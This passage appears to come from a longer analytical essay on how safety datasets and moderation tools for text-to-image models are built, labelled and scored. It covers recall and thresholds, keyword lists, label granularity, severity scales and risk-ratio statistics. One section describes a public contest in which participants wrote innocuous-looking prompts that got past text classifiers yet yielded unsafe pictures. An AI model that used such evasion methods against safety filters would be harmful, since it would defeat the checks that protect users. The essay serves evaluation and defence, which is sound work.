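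Text moderation also misses some categories of harm far more often than others. If the 1,000 harmful prompts were unaltered and spread evenly over the nine categories, OpenAI's service would flag about 274 of them at the category rates above. Sexual content, hate and physical harm would make up a third of the harmful prompts but 70% of the flagged ones. The service would flag only four of the 111 harassment prompts. A developer whose image model did well on a benchmark built from the flagged prompts would have learned little about how the model handles most of the categories.

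These tools are now out of date, since newer models have replaced GPT-4o and providers change services without renaming them. The 2026 measurements don't repeat the test with current tools, but they suggest that text filters still miss a lot. In *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), which tests for harms that depend on cultural knowledge, one prompt filter let through 98.9% of the culture-specific prompts and 92.1% of the control prompts. The prompt filter in ChatGPT Images 2.0 did better in OpenAI's own tests, but those count harmful pictures rather than harmful texts.

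### Why text tools miss harm

Some tools have no category for certain harms. OpenAI's service returns scores for a fixed list that doesn't include copyright or political content, so its low recall there is expected. Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect when they put a text classifier in front of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The risk ratio fell from 0.790 to 0.170 on average, but only from 0.737 to 0.627 for company logos. GPT-4o had an advantage because Jin and colleagues gave it the category definitions that their annotators used. But missing categories explain only a little of the gap between GPT-4o and OpenAI's service. Without the copyright and political prompts, the service's recall on the unaltered prompts rises from about 30% to 35%, while GPT-4o's stays near 89%.

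OpenAI's moderation service missed most of the harmful prompts mainly because the threshold was too high for this material. A moderation service typically gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the user or the provider decides how high a score must be to flag the text. Jin and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. OpenAI's service reached 0.933, the best result of any tool in the test, so it ranked the prompts well.

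*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found something similar for pictures. OpenAI's moderation system scored 0.94 on the same measure for violent images, with a precision of 93.4% but a recall of only 68.6%.

A builder who has the raw scores can therefore lower the threshold and accept more false alarms, ideally after measuring the errors at each setting on a sample of labelled prompts. GPT-4o had no adjustable threshold in this test because it answered only "safe" or "unsafe". Its area under the curve, 0.680, is the average of its recall and the share of harmless prompts that it passed, as is true of any labeller with two answers. Jin and colleagues had to change its instructions to change its behaviour. Adding example prompts for each category roughly halved the false-positive rate, from 0.548 to 0.287, and lowered recall from 0.908 to 0.867.

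Tools that depend on telltale words do badly when the harm depends on what the words mean to a particular reader. The filter in *CuRSE-Bench* stopped fewer of the culture-specific prompts than of the control prompts, which are more likely to contain an obvious cue. However, GPT-4o caught 92.2% of the harassment prompts that OpenAI's service missed, so the necessary context was usually in the text of those prompts, although GPT-4o's many false alarms make it hard to say how much of its success was understanding.

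### Prompts that look safe

A harder case is a prompt with no alarming words that still produces a harmful picture. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) collected such prompts through a public contest. Participants typed a prompt, saw up to 12 pictures from several image models, and could submit the prompt with an unsafe picture. Five professional raters judged the picture and the prompt in each of about 1,500 submissions, and they considered about 48% of the prompts unsafe.

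Quaye and colleagues compared these judgements with three automatic labellers. The first was a group of five proprietary text classifiers, which counted a prompt as unsafe if any of the five gave it a high probability of harm. The second was the Perspective API, which flagged any prompt that scored at least 0.7 on any of six attributes. The third was an open classifier that its developers had fine-tuned on 19,604 Reddit posts. The recall, false-positive rates and kappas below are calculated from the published percentages.

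| Labeller | Prompts flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Cohen's kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.26% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.01 |
| Five proprietary classifiers | 23% | 31% | 16% | 0.15 |
| Reddit-trained classifier | 54% | 61% | 48% | 0.13 |

All three agree with people hardly more often than chance, even though one flags almost nothing and another flags more than half of the prompts. People consider nearly half of the prompts flagged by the Reddit-trained classifier to be safe, but a builder who chose by the number of harmful prompts found would prefer it.

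The proprietary classifiers seem to have reacted to words that name groups of people. On prompts in which at least two raters saw sensitive terms, such as references to race or religion, their recall rose to 55%, but their false-positive rate also rose, to 38%. On prompts whose harmful meaning was indirect, their recall was only 9%.

Raters judged 86.7% of the pictures unsafe when people had called the prompt unsafe but the classifiers had passed it, compared with only 37.1% when the classifiers had flagged a prompt that people considered safe. With the groups combined, the prompts in this collection that the classifiers flagged were less likely to have unsafe pictures (60%) than those they passed (74%).

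One likely reason is that participants submitted 407 pictures as examples of stereotypes or bias, but a majority of raters confirmed the problem in only three. Prompts for such pictures often name a nationality or another group, which the classifiers tend to flag, even though the raters judged many of the pictures harmless.

These numbers are not error rates for ordinary prompts, because participants earned points when raters judged a prompt safe and its picture unsafe, which gave them a reason to write prompts that text classifiers would pass. Raters also judged the picture first and could still see it when they judged the prompt, so a disturbing picture may have made its prompt seem worse. Some of their apparent skill at reading prompts probably came from having seen the result. Quaye and colleagues also counted a prompt as unsafe unless at least three of the five raters called it safe,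 which puts many uncertain cases on the unsafe side.

The published dataset also includes about 12,000 different prompts that participants tried along the way. Only the classifiers labelled these, so anyone who uses them as a list of safe and unsafe prompts should expect many errors of the kind the raters found in the smaller part.

### A keyword list with 92.9% accuracy

Given these results, Zhang and colleagues report a surprisingly high accuracy of 92.9% for a keyword list on T2I-RiskyPrompt. How they built the list explains most of the difference. They gave GPT-4o each prompt with its category, asked for representative keywords, and counted how often each word occurred. For most categories, they kept the 20 or so most frequent words. For political figures, logos and cartoon characters, they kept every distinct name in the prompts, which gave 202, 440 and 198 entries respectively. They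 then tested the list on the same prompts.

The 100% accuracy for logos and cartoon characters is by construction, because the keyword list contains every name used in the prompts. Accuracy is lower where the wording varies more and the list covers only some of it, at 79.4% for miscellaneous disturbing content and 69.2% for miscellaneous illegal content. The two perfect scores raise the average, which weights all 14 subcategories equally.

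The earlier polishing probably also helped by giving the prompts in each category a shared vocabulary. For bloody content and for drug crimes, Zhang and colleagues found that a single keyword detected about 90% of the prompts. Users who write their own prompts are unlikely to be so consistent.

The test also appears to have contained only risky prompts. If so, "accuracy" is just recall, and a list that matched every sentence would score 100%. False alarms could be a serious problem, because the list includes "cash", "store", "bag", "ants", "clown" and "power". It would flag a prompt for a picture of a clown at a children's party or a queue outside a grocery store. Zhang and colleagues report no false-positive rate for the list.

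A fairer test would take the keywords from one part of the dataset and try them on another part, on prompts from a different source, and on harmless prompts. The ready-made list that Jin and colleagues tested on unfamiliar prompts caught about 17% of the unaltered harmful ones. Both the list and the prompts were different, so the gap between 17% and 92.9% doesn't measure the effect of reusing the test data, but it does show that the higher figure is weak evidence about keyword lists in general.

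Zhang and colleagues also conclude that risk is easier to detect in prompts than in pictures, partly because their keyword filter did better than two image filters. The keyword result is weak evidence because the filter's word list came from the same prompts. The text classifier is better evidence because its training didn't depend on such a list, and it also reduced the average risk ratio more than either image filter did. Even so, the conclusion applies to prompts rewritten to make the risk plain.

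### Perspective API as a labeller

Perspective API has been a common source of toxicity labels for text. RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 collection of sentence openings for testing language models, uses its scores, and I2P also includes them. But the service is a poor fit for prompts to image models. According to Quaye and colleagues, its models were trained on millions of comments from online forums, including those of Wikipedia and *The New York Times*. They tested its scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat, which mostly concern how one person speaks to or about another. A calm description of a bloody scene can correctly score low on these attributes, so a low score can be useless as a safety label for a picture.

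The same mismatch appears in I2P, where 1.5% of the prompts counted as toxic but annotators who saw only the text placed 18.3% in conventional harm categories. Toxicity is closer to the harm that evaluators want to measure in chat, where a model can insult or threaten a user, but it still leaves out much of the harm a chat model can do, such as giving polite and accurate instructions for a crime.

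Labels from a hosted service are also hard to reproduce, because the operator can retrain the scoring model and the same text may then receive a different score. If a language model seems less toxic than one tested two years earlier, part of the difference may come from a change in the scorer. To compare the two fairly, researchers have to rescore both sets of outputs with the same version, which they can do only if they have the older outputs and the service still exists.

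Perspective API will close on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its operator offers no direct help with moving to another tool and said it would handle access requests only until February 2026. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) treat the closure as a lesson about measurement infrastructure, since research on language models and online speech had come to depend on the service.

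Existing scores will remain in datasets such as I2P, but researchers won't be able to score new prompts on the same scale once the service closes. Before then, they can score a varied set of texts, have people label the same texts, and save the scores and labels with the date. They can later run a new tool on those texts to see how its scores relate to the old ones and which scores are closer to the human labels.

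## How fine the labels should be

Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier labels for being both coarse and unchecked. These are separate faults, and more detail doesn't always make a label better. Granularity, or how finely labels distinguish harms, depends on how many categories a scheme has, whether it allows several labels per item, whether it grades severity, and whether it includes a risk reason, which is a note of what makes an item harmful.

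### Four kinds of detail

Safety datasets differ in how many categories they use. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) sorts pictures into nudity, violence and safe. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 categories and 55 subcategories for 1.5 million pictures, users' requests about them, and models' responses. A long list can make a dataset look more detailed than it is. Wang and colleagues used the 55 subcategories to search for varied pictures, but the harm labels they release are the 15 broader ones.

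Some harms tend to occur together. In T2I-RiskyPrompt, 558 prompts labelled as bloody content have at least one other label, often terrifying content. An annotator who can give only one label has to drop the others, which makes those harms look rarer than they are.

Content in the same category can differ in severity, as a grazed knee and a massacre both involve blood. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) scores requests to vision-language models from 0 to 10 by the consequences of what the user wants. Scores of 1 to 3 mean minor, reversible harm, 4 to 6 mean irreversible but non-lethal harm, and 7 to 10 mean lethal or catastrophic harm.

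A risk reason can make distinctions that a category name can't. For example, one reason in T2I-RiskyPrompt covers horror clowns with distorted faces but excludes ordinary playful ones. In some categories, though, the reasons are more like another layer of subcategories than notes on individual pictures. Three standard reasons cover over 99% of the bloody-content samples. For logos, each reason names one company, and even the most common ones cover only about 0.5% of the samples.

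| Dataset | Harm categories | Labels per item | Severity | Risk reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardPaint's training pictures | 2 | One | No | No |
| SafeSora | 12 | Several | No | No |
| MME-Safety | 9 | One | 0 to 10 | No |
| SafeAtlas-VL | 15 | One | Five levels | No |
| T2I-RiskyPrompt | 6, with 14 subcategories | Several | No | Yes |

None of these datasets is the finest in every column.

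### Coarse labels and wrong labels

A coarse label is correct but uninformative. Suppose a picture shows a man printing fake banknotes in a basement. Under a policy against depicting crime, "harmful", "illegal activity" and "counterfeiting" are all correct labels, and each is more informative than the one before. "Drug crime" is as detailed as "counterfeiting" but wrong. A coarse label can be fixed by adding information, whereas a wrong label has to be replaced.

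Annotators later found almost no harassment in I2P's harassment category, so a label can be fairly specific and still unreliable. Splitting the category into subcategories would not have made the labels more reliable.

Coarse labels are also easier to get right. Suppose a labeller sorts 100 pictures into subcategories and gets 80 right. Of the 20 errors, 15 are in a different subcategory of the correct main category, and 5 are in the wrong main category. The same answers are then 80% accurate for subcategories and 95% accurate for main categories. Merging subcategories can raise accuracy but never lower it, because anyone who picks the right subcategory has also picked the right main category. Accuracy of 95% on two classes may therefore be a weaker result than 80% on fourteen.

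### What an average can hide

Suppose an evaluator gives two image models the same 1,000 prompts and counts the harmful pictures, with one picture per prompt.

| Category | Prompts | Harmful pictures, model A | Harmful pictures, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 400 | 40 | 8 |
| Sexual content | 300 | 30 | 6 |
| Hate | 200 | 20 | 4 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 10 | 82 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

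Both models have a harm rate of 10%. Model A fails equally often in every category. Model B fails on 2% of the prompts in three categories and on 82% of those about self-harm, so its developer has one urgent problem to fix. With only "harmful" and "harmless" labels, nobody could tell the models apart. Averaging the four category rates instead of pooling the prompts would give 10% for A and 22% for B, which would suggest that B has a problem but not in which category.

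Similar average scores can hide differences between real models. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and PixArt have average risk ratios of 0.790 and 0.774, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 is far worse on explicit pornography, while PixArt is worse on bloody and terrifying content. Someone choosing a model for a children's product would want to know about these differences.

A harm rate can also hide differences in severity. In Shi and colleagues' tests of vision-language models, Qwen3VL-235B gave harmful answers to 11.3% of requests and Claude 4 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, to 11.9%. The average severity of those answers was 60.6 out of 100 for Qwen and 47.8 for Claude. A count of harmful answers alone would have shown almost no difference between the two models. However, a model judge assigned the severity scores, so the 13-point gap is only as reliable as the judge.

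### Judging pictures with a definition or a risk reason

Zhang and colleagues tested whether risk reasons help a vision-language model recognise harmful pictures. The model answered yes or no to whether a picture matched a description. The description was either the general definition of the picture's category or the risk reason that people had written for the prompt. The table gives the share of pictures that each of six models judged correctly. The average covers all 14 subcategories.

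| Judge | Average, definition | Average, reason | Illegal trade, definition | Illegal trade, reason | Explicit pornography, definition | Explicit pornography, reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.645 | 0.848 | 0.022 | 0.570 | 0.972 | 0.964 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.678 | 0.823 | 0.028 | 0.679 | 0.958 | 0.905 |
| InternVL2.5-32B | 0.761 | 0.881 | 0.028 | 0.788 | 0.988 | 0.964 |
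| Qwen-2.5-VL-3B | 0.710 | 0.918 | 0.024 | 0.860 | 0.974 | 0.952 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 0.593 | 0.765 | 0.022 | 0.657 | 0.914 | 0.604 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-32B | 0.728 | 0.895 | 0.052 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 0.847 |

The average rose for every judge, but a few categories account for much of the gain. For Qwen-2.5-VL-3B, the best judge with reasons, more than half of the increase came from illegal trade and other illegal content, and its score for the latter rose from 0.082 to 0.899. All six judges did worse on explicit pornography, bloody content, terrifying content and political figures when they had the reasons. Most of these drops were small, but Qwen-2.5-VL-7B's score for explicit pornography fell from 0.914 to 0.604.

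The accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report is almost certainly recall, as in their keyword test. They mention no harmless pictures in the test, and the lowest scores make it very unlikely that there were many. When given the definition, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B scored 0.001 on logos, so it must have answered "no" nearly every time. Those answers would have been correct for harmless pictures, so the score would have been much higher if the test had included a fair number of them.

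This test therefore doesn't penalise a judge for false alarms. That matters more for the reasons than for the definitions, because a judge given a description of cash changing hands in a dark alley may label any dark alley as a crime scene. The experiment can't show how often this happened. Zhang and colleagues probably had pictures they could have used to check, because the prompts they kept would also have produced about 4,900 pictures that are not among the dataset's harmful ones. Many of these presumably came close to the intended harm without showing it.

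Zhang and colleagues calculated the risk ratios of image models this way, so false alarms would inflate those ratios too. With two pictures per prompt, a perfectly safe model would get a risk ratio of 0.19 if the judge had an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging each picture.

### Why the definitions failed

Zhang and colleagues think the definitions were too general, so the judges relied on the kinds of harm covered in their safety training. The wording of the definitions suggests a more specific problem. Illegal trade is defined as the unauthorised transport or sale of firearms, explosives or other restricted goods, but the most common risk reasons in that category are secretive dealing in dark or enclosed places (27% of the samples) and covert handovers of money (17%). A judge shown two people exchanging an envelope in an alley, with no restricted goods in view, would be following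 the definition if it answered "no".

The definition for logos has a similar fault. It covers unauthorised use, but a picture doesn't show whether the company gave permission. The risk reasons leave out that condition and name only the company whose logo appears. By contrast, the definitions for bloody content and political figures describe something visible. The first covers any image featuring blood, and the second any image of a political leader or public official. All six judges had a recall of at least 0.88 with these two definitions.

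The reasons therefore changed the standard as well as adding detail. Rewriting the definition in visual terms might have achieved some of the same gain without a separate note for every prompt. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain came from detailed reasons and how much from making up for badly worded definitions.

The falls in the other categories may have the opposite cause. A risk reason is narrower than a category, so a picture can be pornographic without containing the element that the reason describes. The judge is then right to answer "no" to the question it received, but the test counts this as a missed harmful picture. Asking about both the category and the reason, and flagging the picture if either answer is "yes", would avoid many of these misses but cause more false alarms.

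The method also needs a reason for each prompt, which reviewers can write only after seeing the pictures generated from it. An evaluator running T2I-RiskyPrompt on a new image model already has these reasons and can sensibly use them. A filter in a public service has only the user's new prompt and the picture, so it would have to work from general descriptions.

### When finer labels blur

Severity levels are useful only if people can tell them apart, and Wang and colleagues give mixed evidence that they can. Their scale has five levels, from "safe core" to "unsafe core". Three people each compared 500 pairs of items and said which was riskier or whether they were equal. When the labels were two or more levels apart, people agreed with the labels' order 80.2% of the time and reversed it 5.8% of the time. For neighbouring levels, they agreed 61.8% of the time, called the items equal 22.4%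 of the time and reversed the order 15.8% of the time. When two items had the same level, people still judged one riskier in about a third of the pairs.

In a second study, five people assigned levels to 600 items, and the researchers took the most common answer as the reference. The dataset's labels matched it exactly 52.5% of the time and came within one level 83.8% of the time. If both sets of labels were spread evenly over the five levels, random guessing would give 20% and 52%. The labels are therefore informative, but a one-level difference is weak evidence about any particular item.

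Most of the labels don't measure severity directly, so these results don't rule out that people can grade severity in five steps. For requests and responses, Wang and colleagues ran three safety models. One could answer safe, controversial or unsafe, and the other two only safe or unsafe, which allows 12 combinations. They grouped these into five levels according to how often other datasets labelled items with each combination unsafe. The models agreed at the ends of the scale and disagreed most in the middle.

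The scale is thus closer to a measure of confidence. A mildly rude remark that all three models flagged would be "unsafe core", while a subtle request that could get someone killed might fall in the middle of the scale because the models disagreed about it. People who compare items by risk may disagree with the scale even if they fully agree with one another.

The uncertain levels are still useful for training. Other datasets had labelled 55.8% of the middle-level requests unsafe, so calling them all unsafe would mislabel the other 44.2%. Wang and colleagues trained models on two-way and five-way versions of the labels and tested them on 11 detection tasks, most of which had only safe and unsafe labels. Going from two levels to five improved results more than any other change they tried. A likely reason is that a model trained on five levels learns which cases are doubtful, which two-way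 labels don't record.

### One label or several

Dhoot and colleagues built GuardPaint, which checks a picture while an image model is still producing it and repaints the parts that break the rules. To train its detector, they had a vision-language model label 82,000 pictures. They tried more detailed labelling, in which a picture could have several labels, but the detector became worse at classifying pictures, so they went back to three exclusive classes.

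They attribute the drop to overlapping training signals but give no figures and describe the experiments as preliminary. The detector was also learning several other tasks, including locating the unsafe region and judging how well a picture fits its prompt, so the result may not hold for a larger model or one that only classifies. Still, a builder who plans to use several labels should first compare them with a single label.

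The simpler scheme has drawbacks too. A picture that contains both nudity and violence must go into one class, which teaches the detector that the other kind of content is absent. Dhoot and colleagues also acknowledge that racist stereotypes and other discriminatory images fall outside their classes and wouldn't set off the detector, however severe.

The reported accuracy of 88% doesn't show how well the scheme works on borderline pictures, because the researchers removed them before dividing the collection into training and test sets. The reference labels came from the vision-language model, so the figure measures how often the detector agreed with another model on fairly clear cases. The detector found 89% of the violent pictures and 78% of those with nudity.

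### Fewer items in each category

Even perfectly accurate fine labels have a statistical cost, because dividing a fixed number of prompts into more categories leaves fewer in each. If a share *p* of *n* independent prompts gives harmful pictures, an approximate 95% interval for the true share is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Several of the illegal-activity subcategories in T2I-RiskyPrompt have fewer than 300 prompts. At a harm rate of 80%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 75.5% to 84.5% with 300 prompts, and from 79% to 81% with all 6,432. A three-point gap between two models could therefore be good evidence of a real difference on the whole dataset, but very weak evidence on one subcategory.

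An evaluator would need about 1,500 prompts to measure a single subcategory to within two points either way, or more than 21,000 for all 14 if each prompt belonged to only one. The number needed is probably higher, because the formula treats the prompts as independent. The prompts on illegal activities recombine a limited set of visual elements, so an image model that draws one element badly may fail on many prompts at once. The interval also doesn't account for labelling mistakes, which more prompts won't remove.

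A small category is enough to detect a serious failure or a large difference between models, but too small for ranking models that perform about equally well. For example, the gap between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and PixArt on explicit pornography would be clear even with 100 prompts.

### Detail without people

Models can also produce fine labels. Wang and colleagues used models to label 1.5 million items by category and level, and Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o score severity on an 11-point scale. A model can fill in as many fields as a labelling scheme includes, so a detailed scheme shows little about how well anyone checked the labels.

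Different parts of the same scheme may also receive different amounts of checking. Four people cross-checked the category and validity of every item in MME-Safety, but Shi and colleagues mention no human check when they describe the severity scoring. GPT-4o scored only some of the items directly, and the others inherited their scores from items with the same underlying aim, on the assumption that the potential harm was the same. This makes the scores consistent, but one mistake spreads to every related item.

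Accuracy in SafeAtlas-VL varies widely between fields. Human reviewers judged 94.3% of 4,500 pictures, requests and responses correct, based mainly on whether they fit their category and one another. The five-level labels matched people's choices only 52.5% of the time. A reader who saw only the 94.3% could easily assume it applied to the levels too.

It is less clear whether people need to write the risk reasons. Zhang and colleagues compared human-written reasons with general definitions but didn't test model-written ones, so their results support specific descriptions without showing that a person has to write them. But when Dhoot and colleagues asked models to explain their reasoning about ambiguous pictures, some gave explanations that the picture didn't support or that contradicted the final label. A model-written reason can therefore be detailed but wrong, and someone would have to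 check a sample against the pictures to find out how often this happens.

### How much detail each use needs

The labels "harmful" and "harmless" may be enough for a pass-or-fail test if the rule is clear and the labels are accurate. For example, a company that will release a model only if fewer than 1% of its pictures break the rules gains little from 55 subcategories. But it needs categories if it sets separate limits for different harms, and severity levels if it tolerates some minor failures but no serious ones.

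Diagnosis needs more detailed labels, because a developer has to know which category is failing. Each important category also needs enough prompts to give a usable estimate. Risk reasons can then help the developer find out whether failures on illegal trade, for example, come from weapons, money or dark alleys. It makes sense to write these reasons for failures that someone will investigate, since the reasons for a category with few failures may never be read.

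Evidence is mixed on whether finer labels help when training filters. Five levels helped Wang and colleagues, but several labels per picture hurt the detector that Dhoot and colleagues built. A builder can keep every label in the dataset, combine them in different ways for training, and compare the resulting filters on the same test pictures. This is only possible if the dataset recorded the separate labels, because nobody can recover them from a single label.

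Detailed labels are most valuable when policies change. Dhoot and colleagues told their labelling model to treat nude classical art as safe, whereas the most common reason given for the explicit pornography label in T2I-RiskyPrompt covers exposed genitalia regardless of artistic intent. A nude marble statue could therefore be labelled safe in one dataset and harmful in the other. If a dataset recorded "nudity" and "sculpture" separately, its users could apply either rule without looking at every picture again.

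The risk reasons in T2I-RiskyPrompt only partly allow this. A service that permitted medical pictures would want to separate surgical blood from blood shed in a fight, but the reason attached to 57% of the bloody samples covers surgery, violence and self-harm together, so someone would have to go back and sort those pictures.

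## Whether prompts produce the harm they are labelled with

A prompt can have an accurate, detailed safety label and still seldom produce the harm it names. If an evaluator gets mostly harmless pictures from an image model, the model may be safe or the prompts may be weak, and the evaluator can't tell which from the count alone. Weak prompts also waste effort. At the average rates that Zhang and colleagues report, 1,000 pictures would include about 320 harmful ones with prompts from I2P and about 740 with prompts from T2I-RiskyPrompt.

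### Counting pictures and counting prompts

Suppose an evaluator generates *K* pictures for each of *N* prompts, and a judge gives picture *j* of prompt *i* the value *y*ᵢⱼ = 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Then

prompt effectiveness = (1 / *NK*) × Σᵢ Σⱼ *y*ᵢⱼ

risk ratio = (1 / *N*) × Σᵢ maxⱼ *y*ᵢⱼ

Effectiveness is the share of pictures that are harmful, and the risk ratio is the share of prompts that give at least one harmful picture. If *h*ᵢ is the fraction of seeds for which prompt *i* gives a harmful picture, and *K* pictures are generated per prompt, the expected effectiveness is the average of *h*ᵢ over the prompts, and the expected risk ratio is the average of 1 − (1 − *h*ᵢ)ᴷ. Generating more pictures per prompt therefore raises the expected risk ratio but not the expected effectiveness.

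The table shows by how much, for three imaginary datasets that all have an effectiveness of 32%.

| Pictures per prompt | Every prompt harmful 32% of the time | Half the prompts at 4%, half at 60% | 32% of prompts always harmful, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 54% | 46% | 32% |
| 4 | 79% | 56% | 32% |
| 10 | 98% | 67% | 32% |

If every prompt has the same rate of harmful pictures, the risk ratio for the same prompts is 54% with two pictures per prompt and 98% with ten. The ratio is lower when rates vary between prompts, because extra attempts add little for a prompt that has already produced a harmful picture or almost never produces one. With two pictures, the ratio falls by exactly the variance of the rates. In the second dataset, each prompt's rate is 28 points from the mean, so the variance is 0.28² ≈ 0.078 and the ratio falls from 54% to 46%.

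A risk ratio means little unless the evaluator also states the number of pictures per prompt, and a ratio based on two pictures per prompt can't be compared with one based on ten.

### Ten seeds per prompt

Besides I2P, Liu and colleagues measured CoPro and Wukong-Demons with ten seeds per prompt. A language model wrote CoPro's unsafe prompts around a list of harmful concepts, and Liu and colleagues built Wukong-Demons themselves. The last column gives the risk ratio each dataset would have if all its prompts were unsafe at the average rate.

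| Dataset | Unsafe pictures | Prompts with at least one unsafe picture | Same, if all prompts had the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPro | 21.35% | 56.14% | 91% |
| I2P | 32.28% | 82.77% | 98% |
| Wukong-Demons | 54.29% | 90.26% | Over 99.9% |

All three datasets fall below the figures in the last column, so the prompts within each must differ in how often they produce unsafe pictures. The gap is largest for CoPro, where 44% of the prompts produced no unsafe picture in ten attempts, compared with the 9% expected if every prompt had the same rate. CoPro also contains harmless versions of its unsafe prompts. These may partly explain its low figures, but Liu and colleagues don't say whether they included them.

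A prompt that produces ten safe pictures in a row may still produce unsafe ones. If 10% of a prompt's pictures are unsafe, ten in a row will all be safe about 35% of the time. Even if 26% are unsafe, this will happen about 5% of the time.

GPT-4o-mini labelled the pictures in Wukong-Demons, and OpenAI's moderation model assessed them as well. People then checked about a tenth of the pictures, mostly those on which the two models' results differed. Liu and colleagues report high agreement between these people and the final labels but give no figure.

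### Six datasets on eight image models

Zhang and colleagues compared the effectiveness of T2I-RiskyPrompt and five older datasets. They used only prompts on pornography, violence, disturbing content and illegal activity, which all six datasets cover, and generated one picture per prompt with each of eight open image models. A classifier for sexual images identified the pornographic pictures, and Q16, which I2P's builders had also used, identified the other harmful pictures. The fourth column below is calculated from the individual models' results.

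| Dataset | Prompts tested | Average, eight models | Average without SD3 and FLUX | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HiDream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 3,270 | 0.320 | 0.335 | 0.336 | 0.224 |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 434 | 0.455 | 0.479 | 0.447 | 0.327 |
| T2ISafety | 424 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.538 | 0.540 |
| T2VSafetyBench | 1,961 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.520 | 0.486 |
| SafeSora | 2,785 | 0.551 | 0.565 | 0.589 | 0.518 |
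| T2I-RiskyPrompt | 3,484 | 0.741 | 0.730 | 0.690 | 0.765 |

T2I-RiskyPrompt scores highest on all eight models. I2P's low score is consistent with other measurements. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, Schramowski and colleagues found 39% of the images generated from I2P prompts inappropriate, compared with 33.6% here. With SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, Liu and colleagues used a vision-language model and found 32.3% unsafe, while the classifiers here flagged 28.6%.

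One objection to the comparison is that T2I-RiskyPrompt had already been filtered for validity using Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and FLUX. The filtering used seeds 666 and 2024, and the comparison also used seed 666. If the other settings were the same, the SD3 and FLUX scores come from pictures that reviewers had already seen when they decided which prompts to keep.

Without those two models, T2I-RiskyPrompt still has the highest average, at 0.730 against 0.565 for SafeSora, the next best dataset. It is the only one of the six whose average falls when they are left out, but the filtering may not be the main reason. Its lead over SafeSora averages 26 points on SD3 and FLUX and 24 points on CogView4 and HiDream, two other recent models that were not used in the filtering. On the three oldest models, the lead is between 8 and 15 points. The lead is likely larger on newer models because they follow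 detailed prompts more closely, so clear writing makes more difference.

### Weak detectors

The classifiers' accuracy is a more serious worry. When Zhang and colleagues tested them on harmful images from all 14 subcategories of T2I-RiskyPrompt, Q16 recognised 47.9% on average and the sexual-image classifier only 17.1%. Those averages understate their accuracy in this comparison, where each classifier was mostly used on the kinds of image it detects well. The sexual-image classifier caught over 91% of the pornographic images. Q16 caught between 78% and 95% in the subcategories for violence, disturbing content, drugs and theft, but only 21% for illegal trade and 30% for other illegal content.

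Suppose a detector has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, and the true share of harmful pictures is *e*. The measured share is then

*m* = *r* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*)

With a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.09, a measured share of 0.741 corresponds to a true share of 0.86, and SafeSora's measured 0.551 corresponds to 0.61. The true gap would be wider than the measured one, because such errors shrink the measured differences between datasets as long as the error rates are the same for each.

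Q16's recall may differ between the two datasets, because polished prompts could produce pictures in which the harm is larger, more central and easier to detect. If recall were 0.85 on pictures from T2I-RiskyPrompt but only 0.65 on pictures from SafeSora, SafeSora's true share would be 0.82 and most of the gap between the datasets would disappear. People could check this by labelling a few hundred pictures from each dataset, but Zhang and colleagues don't report doing so.

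The classifiers also can't confirm that a picture shows the harm in the prompt's label. Q16 flags many kinds of inappropriate content, so a prompt about shoplifting would count as effective if its picture showed a corpse but no theft. The judge that uses risk reasons does check for the intended harm, but the older datasets have no risk reasons for it to use.

### What raised the score

Zhang and colleagues credit their dataset's high effectiveness to manual checking of the pictures, but they also polished the prompts and tested only the finished dataset. They also compare the dataset with three of its own sources, I2P, T2VSafetyBench and SafeSora, so the comparison is partly between original prompts and a rewritten selection of them.

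Filtering alone could account for a little of the gain or most of it, depending on how strict the filter is. Suppose half the prompts in a pool produce harmful pictures 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, so the pool's effectiveness is 50%. If reviewers look at four pictures per prompt and keep every prompt with at least one harmful picture, they keep nearly all the stronger prompts but also 59% of the weaker ones, and effectiveness on new pictures rises to only 58%. If they require at least three harmful pictures, they discard nearly all the weaker prompts, and effectiveness rises to 78%.

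Writing prompts clearly may be enough to raise the share of unsafe pictures substantially. To build Wukong-Demons, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for terms that directly depict a kind of harm, then had a language model write 20 short scene descriptions around each term. They didn't filter the terms manually, and they mention no step that removed prompts that produced harmless pictures. Even so, 54% of the pictures were unsafe, compared with 32% for I2P. A language model also wrote the prompts in CoPro, and its lower result suggests that using a model isn't sufficient by itself. Asking for things that can be seen may explain the higher share for Wukong-Demons, but this is hard to judge because CoPro also contains harmless prompts.

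Testing polishing and filtering separately would be simple. An evaluator would take a random sample of the 12,251 collected prompts and measure the effectiveness of the original and polished versions, each with and without filtering, on image models and seeds that the filtering hadn't used. A further test could compare filtering by people with filtering by a model. Without that comparison, even a proven benefit from filtering wouldn't be evidence that people need to do it.

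### Rankings that change with the prompts

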